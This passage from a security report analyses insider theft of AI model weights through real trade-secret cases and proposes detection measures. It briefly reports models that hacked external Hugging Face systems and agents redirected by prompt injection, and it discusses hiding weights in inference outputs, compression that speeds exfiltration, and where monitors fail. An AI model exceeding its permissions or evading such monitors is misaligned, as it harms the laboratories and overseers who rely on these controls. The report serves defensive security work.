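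xAI also alleges that Li deleted his browser history and system logs, and renamed and compressed the files before uploading them. It says he admitted this in two meetings and a handwritten statement, with his criminal defense lawyer present. According to xAI, he also changed the password of the main storage account on the day the company first contacted him, and a week later said he couldn't remember it. The complaint offers no innocent explanation, and xAI says he had no legitimate reason to copy the files. This is one side's account, and Li may tell it differently.

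Some of these forms of concealment would be more useful than others as signals in checkpoint work. Researchers rename and compress model files all the time, so the likelihood ratio for either is probably close to 1. Deleting system logs should be rarer, although people also clear their browser history for privacy or delete old logs to free disk space. A laboratory needs a second copy of the logs to notice the deletion. The security software's logs survived whatever Li deleted, perhaps because he couldn't reach them. If a laboratory copies session records, as people create them, to a place where researchers can't edit them, it can keep the evidence and see that someone removed something.

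xAI later sued OpenAI too. A San Francisco judge dismissed that case in June 2026 because, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to steal trade secrets. The dismissal was with prejudice, as Chen (2026), in *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*, reports, so xAI can't bring the same claims again. Neither report describes a ruling on whether Li took the files. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* notes that the original complaint against Li didn't allege that he ever worked at OpenAI. The present state of xAI's separate case against Li is unclear.

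### OpenAI and Apple accuse each other's recruits

On October 14, 2026, OpenAI told a federal court that a former employee had sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts before returning to Apple after six months at OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026) describes the files as images of an unreleased device, engineering and manufacturing data, and supplier information. OpenAI also says it understands that he briefed Apple's senior leadership on its product plans.

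OpenAI says it learned of the transfers through a forensic investigation arising from Apple's lawsuit against it. The employee's last day was June 2, so OpenAI apparently went about four months without noticing. According to CNN's *OpenAI accuses former employee of leaking intel on AI device to Apple* (2026), he sent the last file on his final day, which suggests he sent others earlier.

OpenAI says that some of the files went out just after midnight in Singapore, which is about 9 a.m. on the previous day in California. A log kept in California time would show the transfer on an ordinary Monday morning, while one kept in Singapore time would show it in the middle of the night on the employee's last day. The time zone therefore affects two signals, the hour of the transfer and whether it happened on the last day. Erola and colleagues had the same difficulty with server times.

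Apple says it began investigating on Friday, October 9, the afternoon OpenAI contacted it. It says that by Monday it had found no OpenAI confidential information, and that it asked for details so it could search again, but OpenAI went to court instead of replying. Apple's search result is weak evidence about the transfers, because files in a personal account may never reach a new employer's systems. The court has made no findings on either side's account.

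In the lawsuit that led to this discovery, Apple accuses former employees of taking its secrets to OpenAI. Apple claims that one of them, Chang Liu, found he could still reach its network storage after he left (Fortune, 2026). He allegedly joked about this in a message to a colleague, then downloaded dozens of confidential hardware files. Apple also says that when the colleague moved to OpenAI, he helped her copy files without alerting its security team. OpenAI denies Apple's claims.

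Some of Apple's other evidence may have an innocent explanation. According to people who spoke to The Information, many former employees still had confidential Apple files because of a company policy. Apple closed most of their accounts when they resigned, but they could still open files colleagues had shared with them. Apple's lawyers had sent stern letters to some of the more than 400 former employees now at OpenAI, saying they had confidential material. If the anonymous sources are right, the letters would have reached people who had never tried to take anything.

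OpenAI has also published messages from January 2026 in which an Apple employee appears to be transferring files for a departing colleague. The colleague thanks the employee and asks for the remaining files, describing some as files they had created. This would look much like theft to someone who could see only the file transfers. However, OpenAI chose which messages to publish, and they don't show whether Apple had allowed the transfer. The parties are planning for a trial in July 2027.

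### How long the copying went unnoticed

Each company had, or could have recovered, some record of the copying before it knew anything was wrong. The table compares the dates in the three main cases.

| Case | When the copying happened | When the company knew | Delay | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, main uploads | May 2022 to May 2023 | December 29, 2023 | 8 to 19 months | News of his pitch to investors |
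| Ding, later uploads | December 2, 2023 | By December 8, 2023 | Up to 6 days | Google detected the transfer |
| Li (alleged) | July 25, 2025 | August 11, 2025 | 17 days | A routine review of exfiltration logs |
| OpenAI's former employee (alleged) | Partly on June 2, 2026 | By October 9, 2026 | About 4 months for the last files | A forensic investigation for a lawsuit |

Monitoring of outgoing files led to the two quickest discoveries, while the two slowest needed information from outside the logs. The sample is small, but it suggests that companies often record a suspicious transfer without anyone judging it suspicious at the time.

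Even the fastest of these discoveries took six days, which is enough time to copy stolen weights many times and pass them on. Early discovery would still help the laboratory find out who has the copies, and perhaps stop the thief before they leave the country.

### Theft near resignation

Most of the known copying happened shortly before the person left. Li allegedly copied his files three days before resigning, and OpenAI's former employee allegedly sent some files on his last day. Older cases fit this pattern. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison* describes Peter Kisang Kim, who pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets from the chip maker Broadcom before he left. He later referred to the stolen material while working for a Chinese startup.

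Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car project, now called Waymo, and later became an executive at Uber. U.S. Department of Justice prosecutors said he "took a trade secret on his way out the door" and presented evidence that he had downloaded thousands of files from an internal server. They dropped the remaining 32 charges in a plea agreement, so the downloads were background to his sentence of 18 months in prison. The case is therefore weak evidence for treating a bulk download as proof of theft, even though the judge called the crime "massive in scale". President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

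Ding's case fits the pattern less well. He uploaded the December files 24 days before resigning, but he had taken most of the known material 8 to 19 months before. A review of his last 30 days would have found only the files Google already knew about.

These cases can't show what share of all thefts happen near departure, because companies investigate people who leave more closely. If a laboratory examines every departing employee and hardly anyone else, nearly all the thefts it finds will be by departing employees. An insider who stays for years and regularly sends out files could be missing from the public record.

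A hypothetical calculation shows how strong the signal might be. Suppose 150 people leave the example laboratory each year. The 30 days before each gives notice add up to about 640 person-weeks, or 1.3% of the laboratory's 50,000 a year. If half of all thefts happen in those weeks, the likelihood ratio is about 39 (0.5 ÷ 0.013). That would raise prior odds of 1 to 50,000 to about 1 to 1,300, so almost every leaver would still be innocent.

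Departure can matter more when combined with a transfer. In the earlier example, sending a complete model to an unapproved address had a likelihood ratio of 800. If the two signals were independent, the odds of theft would be about 1 to 1.6. But honest people who are about to leave may be more careless about where they put copies. If they sent complete copies to unapproved addresses in 0.5% of weeks instead of 0.1%, the transfer's likelihood ratio would fall to 160 and the combined odds to about 1 to 8. A laboratory could measure this rate from the records of people who have already left.

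The laboratory also usually learns about a resignation after the copying. On July 25, when Li allegedly took the files, xAI didn't yet know that he was leaving, so a detector that becomes more sensitive once someone gives notice would have missed the copying. The laboratory has to review each leaver's past activity instead, which for 150 leavers a year means only about three reviews a week. A reviewer who considers only transfers out of the laboratory could probably cover a year or more for each person. In Ding's case, a review of the previous 12 months would have caught the uploads from the last four months or so of his main uploading period, and might have prompted someone to look further back.

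### The same signals in honest work

The table compares five signals with four of the cases. Only the first column is based on a conviction, and some of its details come from the indictment. The other three cases are accusations. The last column gives a legitimate event in checkpoint work that would look similar.

| Signal | Ding | Li (alleged) | OpenAI's former employee (alleged) | Liu (alleged) | Honest counterpart |
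|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination outside the company's control | Two personal cloud accounts | Personal storage | Personal accounts | Downloads after he had left | An evaluation on a newly rented cluster |
| Concealment | Changed file formats; someone else scanned his badge | Deleted logs; renamed and compressed files | None reported | Helped a colleague avoid the security team | Converting or renaming a checkpoint; clearing disk space |
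| Departure | Last uploads 24 days before resigning, most 8 to 19 months before | 3 days before resigning | Some files on the last day | After leaving | Handing over a project before changing jobs |
| Out-of-scope access | None apparent | None apparent | None reported | Used access that should have ended | Helping another team with a failed run |
| Bulk volume | Over 500 or 1,000 files in a year | Not stated | Over 100 files | Dozens of files | Every scheduled save, conversion and evaluation |

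Destination is the most consistent signal, partly because of how companies find thefts. Software that watches for uploads to personal accounts will mostly find people who used personal accounts. Destination is also close to the definition of theft, since the files have to end up somewhere the company doesn't control. We can therefore confirm from the cases that thieves show this signal, but not how often honest employees do.

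That second number could be large. Google employs more than 100,000 people. If 1% of them put a confidential file in a personal account in a given year, to read at home or keep as an example of their work, an alarm on personal accounts would flag at least 1,000 people. If only one of them were a thief, precision would be at most 0.1%. An alarm limited to complete models should be much more precise.

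Out-of-scope access seems to have played little part. Ding's job gave him access to confidential information about Google's AI hardware and software, and Li had responsibilities across xAI's whole system. Prosecutors and the defense disagreed about how well Google restricted the documents Ding took, but the jury's verdict shows that wide access didn't stop them from being trade secrets. Liu's alleged download is the clearest exception. If Apple's account is accurate, any successful login after he left should have raised an alarm. But that alarm would be unreliable under Apple's sharing policy, as The Information's sources describe it, because it would also flag people who only opened a file that a former colleague had shared.

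Volume was modest in three of the four cases and unknown in Li's. An ordinary employee could easily copy a hundred device files in an afternoon. Concealment is the hardest signal to judge, because it can mean anything from changing a file format to an elaborate deception. The badge scans in Ding's case were probably the strongest evidence of dishonesty in any of the four, since few honest employees would arrange to appear present while abroad. But Google checked the camera footage only after it suspected him.

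### Missing thefts and hindsight

A signal that helps confirm a suspicion of theft may be nearly useless for raising one. Google's logs covered Ding's main uploads for many months before anyone acted on them, and the same entries became strong evidence once investigators knew about his company in China. That doesn't mean a detector should have flagged them, because the investigators were looking at one man's history, while a detector would have had to pick him out from everyone else who had uploaded something that year.

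A laboratory can test a signal by taking an entry from a known theft case and counting how many honest employees had a similar entry in the same month. If 200 honest employees uploaded work files to personal accounts in the same month as the thief, the upload alone could not have identified the thief. The laboratory has to use its own logs for this count, because court papers from other companies' cases contain almost nothing about employees who were not accused.

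The cases are also a skewed sample of thefts. Most insider incidents never lead to legal action, according to the survey that Ben Salem and Stolfo cite. Those that do are more likely to involve a competitor or a foreign startup, since a company has more reason to sue when someone could use the material against it. The thieves are probably also less careful than average, because careful ones are harder to catch. Ding, for example, pitched his company at an investor conference while still working at Google. A laboratory that tunes its detector on these cases may miss thieves who are more discreet than Ding.

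Theft of weights over a network should be easier to notice than theft of documents because it creates much more outgoing traffic. Even at a generous 1 MB per page, the 2,000 or so pages that prosecutors described at Ding's trial come to about 2 GB. A 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model is 250 times as large. This advantage disappears if the laboratory regularly sends models of the same size to outside clusters.

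The files in the Ding and Li cases also passed through company laptops, where employers commonly run monitoring software, but a stolen checkpoint could go straight from the cluster to outside storage. To discover a weight theft as quickly as Google discovered the December uploads, a laboratory would need equivalent monitoring records from every machine that can read the weights and reach an outside network.

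## Making legitimate checkpoint work identifiable in advance

Monitoring more machines has limited value, because a thief and an honest engineer can run the same commands with the same permissions. But the laboratory controls access to the weights, and can set it up so that honest work leaves evidence that a theft would lack or that a thief would have to fake.

The value of such a mark depends mostly on how reliably honest researchers leave it. Suppose 80% of thefts lack the mark. If 2% of honest copies also lack it, a missing mark has a likelihood ratio of 40 in favor of theft. The ratio is 400 if 0.2% of honest copies lack the mark, and only 4 if 20% do. A measure so irritating that researchers work around it therefore weakens the evidence as well as wasting the laboratory's time.

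### A stated purpose for each read

The storage system can require an experiment identifier and a short reason, such as "run 212, test 4-bit accuracy", before it opens a complete checkpoint. It saves both with the file event so that an investigator can compare them with what the researcher did next. In this example, the researcher should soon produce a quantized copy and then an evaluation job with the same identifier. If the copy goes to an outside address and no evaluation follows, the records don't match the stated reason.

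It also matters when a researcher gives a reason. Linwei Ding told Google that he wanted his files as evidence of his work, but only after Google had questioned him. A researcher who has to record a reason before starting the work doesn't yet know what the security team will notice, so it is harder to invent a story that fits.

The example laboratory's 1,000 researchers make 20,000 checkpoint copies per working day. Typing a reason for every copy, at 15 seconds each, would take 83 staff hours a day. The job launcher already has the experiment's name, so it can fill in the identifier for scheduled work. If people make only 5% of the copies by hand, the typing falls to about four hours a day.

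When prompted for a reason to read a checkpoint, some people will type "debug" or paste yesterday's reason. A thief can use the identifier of a real project, and an insider on the training team always has one, so a plausible reason is almost no evidence of honesty. The useful signals are missing reasons and reasons that later events contradict. Nobody seems to have published a test of such prompts for checkpoints, so a laboratory could run one for a month without enforcing it and count how many honest reads lack a usable reason.

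### Lineage from each checkpoint to its copies

Lineage is the recorded chain from a checkpoint to every copy, conversion and job derived from it. For deployed models, Zhang and colleagues recommend a related check in which a server confirms, before loading a model, that the file came from a trusted build machine and that its hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, matches a trusted list. This check is meant to catch tampered models, so it traces a file back to its origin. To catch theft, a laboratory has to trace each checkpoint forward to everything people made from it.

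Hashes alone can't link a converted or quantized model to its parent, because conversion changes the file and therefore the hash. The conversion tool has to record the parent file, the new file, the job and the person who launched it. The security team can then see whether a job ever read a given copy. If 30% of honest copies go unread, an unread copy has a likelihood ratio for theft of at most about 3. With these records, the laboratory can automatically ask the owner about any copy that is still unread after two weeks. If owners explain or delete most of them, so that only 3% of honest copies remain unread and unexplained, the ratio for a remaining copy can rise to about 33.

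The team can also compare lineage with the storage logs. A complete read of the weights with no lineage entry means someone used a tool that doesn't record its work, which could be a backup program, an old script or a thief's own program. Failed jobs will cause many mismatches, since a crashed conversion may leave a partial file with no entry. The tools should therefore write one entry before they start reading and another when they finish. The main drawback is that engineers have to update every script that touches a checkpoint.

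Lineage records stop at the laboratory's boundary. In an opinion piece on security for AI development, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish describe a 70-billion-parameter model that leaked from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Reports suggested that Mistral had shared the model with a few other companies and that an employee of one of them leaked it. If so, even a perfect lineage record would have shown only an approved transfer.

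Forensic watermarks, hidden patterns in the weights that help the owner trace a stolen copy, could help with this. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied three defenses in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* and found watermarks the most promising because they were cheap and reasonably robust. A laboratory that gave each partner a differently marked copy could probably tell which one had leaked. But the laboratory would first need to obtain the leaked file, so a watermark is no help against a thief who keeps the model private.

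### Scratch space that empties itself

Researchers need somewhere to copy checkpoints without asking permission. A laboratory can set aside scratch directories, delete everything in them after, say, 14 days, and flag complete copies of the weights anywhere else. Most legitimate copies will then be in an expected place without anyone having to write down a reason. If a researcher asks to keep a file longer, the request is logged with their name and the date.

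Expiry also reduces the number of copies a thief could take. If researchers make 100 complete copies a week and never delete any, the laboratory has 5,200 after a year. With a 14-day limit it has about 200 at any time.

An expiry rule could delete files that someone still needs. A researcher might set aside a broken checkpoint, fall ill, and return three weeks later to find the only evidence of the bug gone. Researchers who lose files this way will start keeping private copies, which the rule was meant to prevent. Warnings and easy renewal would help, although researchers may then write scripts that renew everything.

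File expiry does not prevent a theft on the first day, and it can destroy evidence, such as the array shapes that show whether a file held weights. The laboratory should keep a list of each deleted file's name, size, array shapes, hash and lineage, which would take up far less space than the files.

### Canary checkpoints

A canary is a decoy file that no legitimate task needs, so any access to it is worth asking about. *Monitoring Technologies for Mitigating Insider Threats* (Bowen, Ben Salem and colleagues, 2009) traces the idea to Cliff Stoll of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, who planted fake classified documents with alarms attached while pursuing a German hacker who was selling secrets to the KGB.

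NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* applies the idea to models. Some model files use Pickle, a Python format that can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. This is normally a security hole, but NVIDIA's engineers used it to make a decoy model that contacts a unique internet address when loaded, which alerts the security team. The decoy otherwise works like the original, and an engineer can leave it in a private repository for months with almost no maintenance. NVIDIA says well-placed canaries have few false positives, but doesn't give a measured rate.

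The method may not suit a careful laboratory. NVIDIA itself prefers safer formats such as SafeTensors, which hold only data. A Pickle decoy will look out of place in a laboratory that has banned the format, while allowing Pickle means that other files in that format could run harmful code. A cluster that blocks outside connections would also need an internal server to receive the alerts.

The laboratory can instead have the storage system raise the alert. Bowen and colleagues describe an earlier system in which a file server notified the owner when anyone opened a marked file. This method works with any file format and responds to copying as well as loading. The two methods complement each other because a thief may load the model only after taking it out of the laboratory, where the storage system cannot detect the loading.

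Bowen and colleagues say a good decoy should be believable, enticing and easy to find, and that decoys should differ enough that someone who recognizes one can't recognize the rest from it. They consider enticement probably the most important property, since an intruder may have to open a file to learn that it is fake. A canary checkpoint might therefore be named as a final release candidate and stored near the real ones.

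Evaluation scripts that loop over every checkpoint in a directory will open a decoy checkpoint placed there, as will backup and indexing programs. The laboratory has to exempt known programs from alerts and perhaps tell the owners of common scripts which files to skip, but each person who learns about a decoy makes it less useful. A decoy with no recorded training run looks fake, but inventing a run clutters the experiment records that researchers rely on. A full-size decoy of a trillion-parameter model also takes about 2 TB of storage.

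A rough calculation shows why canaries may still be worthwhile. If honest people open one in 0.01% of person-weeks, the example laboratory gets five false alarms a year. If 30% of thefts involve opening one, the likelihood ratio is 3,000, which raises prior odds of 1 to 50,000 to about 1 to 17, a larger increase than most other single signals could give.

The 30% would depend heavily on who the thief is. Bowen and colleagues expect highly privileged insiders to know that decoys exist and try to avoid them, and they leave aside malicious administrators who control the defenses. Members of the training team also know which checkpoints are real because they helped make them. If only 2% of thefts by such people touch a canary, the ratio falls to 200 and the odds to 1 to 250. An untouched canary is also weak evidence that the people closest to the model haven't stolen it. Canaries should work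 best against hijacked accounts and employees exploring another team's files.

### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how much data can leave the environment that holds the weights. At 10 GB a day, sending out a 1 TB copy takes 100 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The cap has to apply to the whole environment, because 1,000 separate allowances of 10 GB would add up to 10 TB a day.

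The calculation assumes the thief has to send the whole terabyte. Brown and colleagues found that copies can be 16 to 100 times smaller than the original if the thief is willing to do extra work afterward to restore the model. The table shows how smaller copies change transfer times, assuming the thief can use the entire cap. The 1 TB copy stores 16 bits per weight.

| Size of the copy | Cap of 100 GB a day | Cap of 10 GB a day | Cap of 1 GB a day |
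|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 10 days | 100 days | 1,000 days |
| 250 GB (ordinary 4-bit copy) | 2.5 days | 25 days | 250 days |
| 62.5 GB (16 times smaller) | 15 hours | 6 days | 63 days |
| 10 GB (100 times smaller) | 2.4 hours | 1 day | 10 days |

Shorter transfers are also less likely to be discovered. Brown and colleagues model the chance of finishing undetected as (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the daily probability of detection and T is the number of days. If p is 2%, a 100-day transfer finishes undetected 13% of the time, a 6-day transfer 88% and a one-day transfer 98%.

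The evidence for the smallest copies is weaker than for the others. The clearest result came from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, which lost 1.6% of its accuracy on a general-knowledge test at 1.15 bits per weight. That is about 14 times smaller than a 16-bit copy, though the paper rounds it to 16. The evidence for compression of 100 times or more is mostly how closely compressed weights matched the originals in a 70-billion-parameter model, and the paper says only that such compression may be possible. The paper's estimate that compression cuts the time needed from months to days assumes an attacker who has broken into a server that answers customers and has to hide data in its answers, so it doesn't apply directly to a researcher's session.

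A laboratory should probably base its cap on outbound data on the smallest copy of the weights that would still be useful to a thief. To make a 10 GB copy take 100 days, the cap would have to be 100 MB a day for the whole environment. Logs and plots from ordinary research could easily exceed that, so a cap this tight is realistic only for an isolated enclave where people do little except run the model.

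For everything else, the cap works better when combined with approved destinations. At 10 GB a day, sending a 0.5 TB quantized copy to an outside evaluator would take 50 days, so the researcher has to request an exception. The request can name the file, the destination and its owner, and a second person can approve it. Researchers may wait a day for approval, but legitimate transfers of complete models then have an approval on record. This can still fail if the second person approves every request, or if the approved recipient leaks the model, as reportedly happened to Mistral.

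Volkov and colleagues would also limit what people can take out through their own machines. They suggest secure rooms, which people enter without phones or storage devices, and laptops that have no USB ports or printer output and are used only to access the laboratory's systems. People could then take out roughly what can pass through a screen and keyboard. They say secure rooms would be less convenient for auditors, but leave open whether productivity would fall by 20% or by a factor of ten. Neither measure limits what the cluster itself can send, so the laboratory would still need the cap.

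### Why inference servers are easier to watch

Laboratories also keep weights on inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests. A thief who controlled one could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a laboratory can severely limit this by predicting what an uncompromised server would send.

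A language model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A trusted second machine with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore choose almost the same tokens, and data hidden in the output would change some of them. Small rounding differences between runs leave only about 2% of tokens undetermined. The second machine can check a finished answer in a single pass, which is several times faster than writing it, and needs to check only a random sample.

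In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, less than 0.5% of the information in the traffic remained available to a thief. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model from a server that sends 1,000 GB a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. This is a worst-case limit, so real leaks would probably be slower. But the copies that Brown and colleagues describe would cut the 200 days to between 2 and 13.

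Rinberg and colleagues give the false-positive rate as 0.01% in their introduction, but their abstract appears to give 1%. The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. An honest 500-token answer has a 5% chance of containing at least one false alarm at the lower rate and a 99% chance at the higher one.

Rinberg and colleagues also make the strong assumptions that the checking machine is trustworthy, that nobody can tamper with the logs, and that the thief can't predict which answers will be checked. Most importantly, they assume the weights can leave only through the model's answers. They explicitly exclude theft by other routes, such as a developer's laptop, so the method offers no protection against most of the insiders in this report. RAND, an American research organization, has defined five levels of security for model weights. In Rinberg and colleagues' summary, level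 3 should stop criminal groups and insider threats, level 4 most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, and level 5 most of those institutions' top-priority operations. They present their method mainly as a step from level 3 to level 4.

A per-token rule also doesn't specify when to raise an alarm over weeks of traffic. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, address this by accumulating evidence over many answers. Their detector starts with a score of 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by a number above 1 if the mismatches were suspicious, and by 1 or less if they weren't. They choose the multipliers from earlier answers so that honest traffic doesn't raise the score on average. A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching $200, and the same mathematics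 gives an honest server at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching a score of 200. Allowing another 0.5% for errors in measuring honest traffic limits the total chance of a false alarm to 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the detector on four open models, using 1,000 resampled streams of 250 answers for each. It caught every stream from attackers who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and flagged no honest streams. When attackers knew the seed, it caught all of the faster leaks on two of the models but almost none on the other two. The earlier per-token rule, used as an immediate alarm, flagged nearly every honest stream and missed every attacker without the seed. This was a harsh test, since Rinberg and colleagues had left operators to decide how to combine the flags. The two papers aren't fully independent, because Keri Warr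 of Anthropic is an author of both.

The fastest undetected leak on Qwen3-30B-A3B carried 0.03 bits per token. If a server sent 1,000 GB of text a day at 4 bytes per token, and every answer leaked at that rate, leaking 1 TB would take almost three years, and leaking a copy 16 times smaller would take about 66 days. A monitor that ran for longer than 250 answers might catch some of these leaks, but only if they produced more mismatches than honest traffic. The 1% limit also assumes that later prompts, software and hardware behave like those used for calibration, so the laboratory has to recalibrate after each change.

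A research cluster can't match these error rates. Its legitimate output includes converted weights, activation caches, plots and half-finished files, and no second machine can predict what a researcher will do next. A laboratory could still apply the idea to single files. If a researcher declares that a 330 GB file holds activations for a particular text, a trusted job can recompute a few of the arrays and compare them. The laboratory could also move work that needs only a model's answers onto an interface like the one Shah and colleagues propose, where replay is possible.

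### Sessions in which AI agents act

Many research sessions now include actions that no person typed. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000. If these agents work under researchers' accounts, the logs will attribute the agents' actions to those researchers, who may not have been working at the time.

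Anthropic screens agents much more closely than any laboratory is likely to screen its staff. Mint reports that a monitor examines every action before it happens, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 21,000. A separate system reviews transcripts afterward and flags one or two per 1,000, or about 100,000 a week, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Further automated review reduces these to about 50 for people to read. The figures come from Anthropic and cover misbehavior in general. The press reports leave out how many of the blocked actions were harmful, how many harmful ones got through, and whether any involved weights.

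An investigator has to be able to tell who or what performed each action. The simplest way is to give every agent its own identity, linked to the person who launched it. For any action that touches the weights, the record should include:

- the agent or person that issued the command, and the model version if it was an agent
- the person who launched the agent, including any agents in between
- the instructions the agent received and the outside text it read
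- whether a person approved the step.

An agent's session can then be easier to judge than a person's, because the instructions already state a purpose. But Zhang and colleagues describe prompt injection, in which text in a retrieved document or a tool's output redirects an agent. An outsider could therefore take control of an agent that a researcher launched honestly, without stealing a password. Agents may also exceed their instructions without any outsider's involvement. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked external systems at Hugging Face.

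Baselines built for people fit agents badly. Facade doesn't cover agents, and they can work at any hour. If the logs combine agents' activity with that of the researcher who runs them, the researcher's normal volume grows until a theft by the researcher no longer stands out. It makes more sense to compare each agent with other agents doing the same kind of task, since there will be plenty of them. Higher volume would still produce more false alerts. If agents made ten times as many checkpoint copies as the example laboratory's 5 million a year, a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate would produce 50,000 false alerts a year instead of 5,000.

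Separate identities are somewhat less convenient for researchers, who have to set permissions for each agent and may come back to find that one stopped overnight to wait for approval. People can't approve many steps at this scale. If one in 1,000 of Anthropic's decisions needed a person's consent, its staff would face a million requests a month. A laboratory could require approval only for rare actions, such as sending a complete model outside the cluster.

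When an agent copies a checkpoint, the laboratory needs a record of the agent, the researcher it was working for, and the full instructions, kept where neither the researcher nor the agent can edit it. If the log named only the agent, a researcher who had asked for the copy could later blame the software. A researcher could also be wrongly blamed if the log left out the agent and the agent had followed instructions hidden in a web page.

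## Investigating a flagged session

Most flagged sessions will turn out to be honest work. At the example laboratory, the rule that requires two signals produces about 59 false alerts a year and usually at most one true alert. An investigation should therefore begin with checks that can be done without the researcher noticing, and move to interviews or suspensions only if those checks don't explain the session.

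In two hypothetical sessions, a researcher who resigned the week before copies a 1 TB checkpoint (500 billion weights at 16 bits) to a scratch directory one evening and converts it to 8 bits, producing a 0.5 TB file. The commands are identical, and both sessions set off an alert. In session A, a job compares the 8-bit copy with the original the next morning, and the scratch directory's automatic cleanup deletes both new files two weeks later. In session B, no job ever reads the 8-bit copy, and a duplicate of it is in a cloud storage account that the laboratory doesn't control.

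### Preserving the record

The security team first saves anything that might disappear, including the researcher's command history, the storage and network logs, the list of scheduled jobs, and the records of any AI agents that worked under the account. The team also stops automatic deletion of the files in question and keeps everything where neither the researcher nor their manager can edit it.

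The case of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, shows why this comes first. According to the New York Court of Appeals' *People v. Aleynikov* (2018), he uploaded source code for the bank's high-frequency trading system to a server in Germany on June 5, 2009, his last day there. He was about to join a start-up that planned to build its own system. He compressed and encrypted the files, later erased the compressed copies, and backdated his script so that it looked two years old. He also removed the copying commands from his computer's command history. Goldman noticed the transfers about three weeks later, and its investigators found the missing commands in a backup on the company's network.

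The backup showed both the upload and the attempt to hide it. The federal indictment alleged that Aleynikov had deleted his command history, according to *United States of America v. Sergey Aleynikov* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2010). The evidence at his later state trial was that he had removed particular commands. That is more incriminating, because many honest people clear their whole history out of habit, but few would delete only the lines that copied source code.

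A backup only helps if it goes back far enough. *Insider Threats* (McGough, Wall and colleagues, 2015) describes Ben-ware, a prototype monitoring system that keeps its raw messages for a set number of days in case analysts need them. A two-week limit would have lost Aleynikov's commands, and a six-month limit would have lost all of Linwei Ding's main uploads at Google.

Saving the record doesn't rule out any explanation by itself. Contacting the researcher before the record is saved can lead to lost evidence, because a thief might destroy it and an honest researcher might delete it while hurrying to tidy up after a worrying message.

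### Writing down the competing explanations

Next, before looking further, the team should list the possible explanations and what it would expect to find if each were true. Otherwise, it can easily read every new fact as support for its first theory.

| Explanation | What the team should find if it is true | What would count strongly against it |
|---|---|---|
| The file is not a model | Array shapes that vary with the input, or a size that doesn't fit | Shapes and lineage that match the checkpoint |
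| Legitimate work | A job or colleague that needed the copy; a destination the laboratory controls | A destination that nobody can account for |
| Careless breach | An unapproved account that the researcher hands over when asked | Selectively deleted commands |
| Hijacked account | A login from an unfamiliar machine, or while the researcher was elsewhere | The researcher's confirmation that they ran the commands |
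| Theft by the researcher | A copy that the researcher controls and keeps | Every copy accounted for, with no gaps in the logs |

The top row is worth writing down, even if it looks obvious, because a mistake of that kind led to the arrest of Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, in May 2015. Prosecutors accused him of sending colleagues in China information about a superconductor device called a pocket heater. *U.S. government dismisses accusations of wire fraud against Xiaoxing Xi* (Conover, 2015) reports that in 2006 he had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the company behind the device. But the emails concerned a different technology that had been public for years, according to *Xi v. United States*, a page by the ACLU, which represents him. Prosecutors dropped the charges that September.

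Justia's *Xi v. Haugen* (2023), a summary of an appeal in Xi's later lawsuit, notes that the inventor of the pocket heater had allegedly explained the mistake. Xi alleges that the lead FBI agent knew the truth all along. If so, a written list wouldn't have changed the agent's mind, but a supervisor reading it could have asked which expert had looked at the emails. A laboratory could similarly mistake a cache of activations for weights. In both sessions here, the array shapes match the checkpoint, so the file does contain weights.

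McGough and colleagues divide rule-breakers more finely. A negligent employee doesn't realize they are breaking a rule, while an ambitious one knows but does it to get ahead. They treat whistle-blowers separately, as people who act against the organization with what they see as good intentions. One of their invented examples is a chief executive who routinely takes files out of the secure system to work on the train. These distinctions affect what the laboratory should do afterwards, though the session record may look the same in every case.

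Thieves also try to create innocent explanations. Some of the evasion techniques MITRE collected from its volunteers were meant to make the activity look harmless or like someone else's. An explanation that fits the record should therefore remain only a possibility until the team has checked it against evidence the researcher couldn't have arranged.

### Tracing every copy to its present location

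Lineage records show the copies that the laboratory's tools made, and the team searches the storage and network logs for any others. The team then finds out who can read each copy and whether the laboratory can delete it. If every copy is in the scratch directory, and the machines that could read them sent out less data than the smallest useful copy contains (perhaps 10 GB for this model, on the most pessimistic estimate), the weights didn't leave over the network. That nearly rules out theft, unless someone could have plugged in a disk.

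In session A, the team finds only the 1 TB copy and the 8-bit copy in the scratch directory. In session B, it also finds a 0.5 TB transfer to a cloud address that is not on the approved list. The team can ask the infrastructure and purchasing staff whether the laboratory rents that address, without naming the researcher. If they recognize it, the session is probably legitimate. If they don't, a careless breach, a hijacked account and theft all remain possible.

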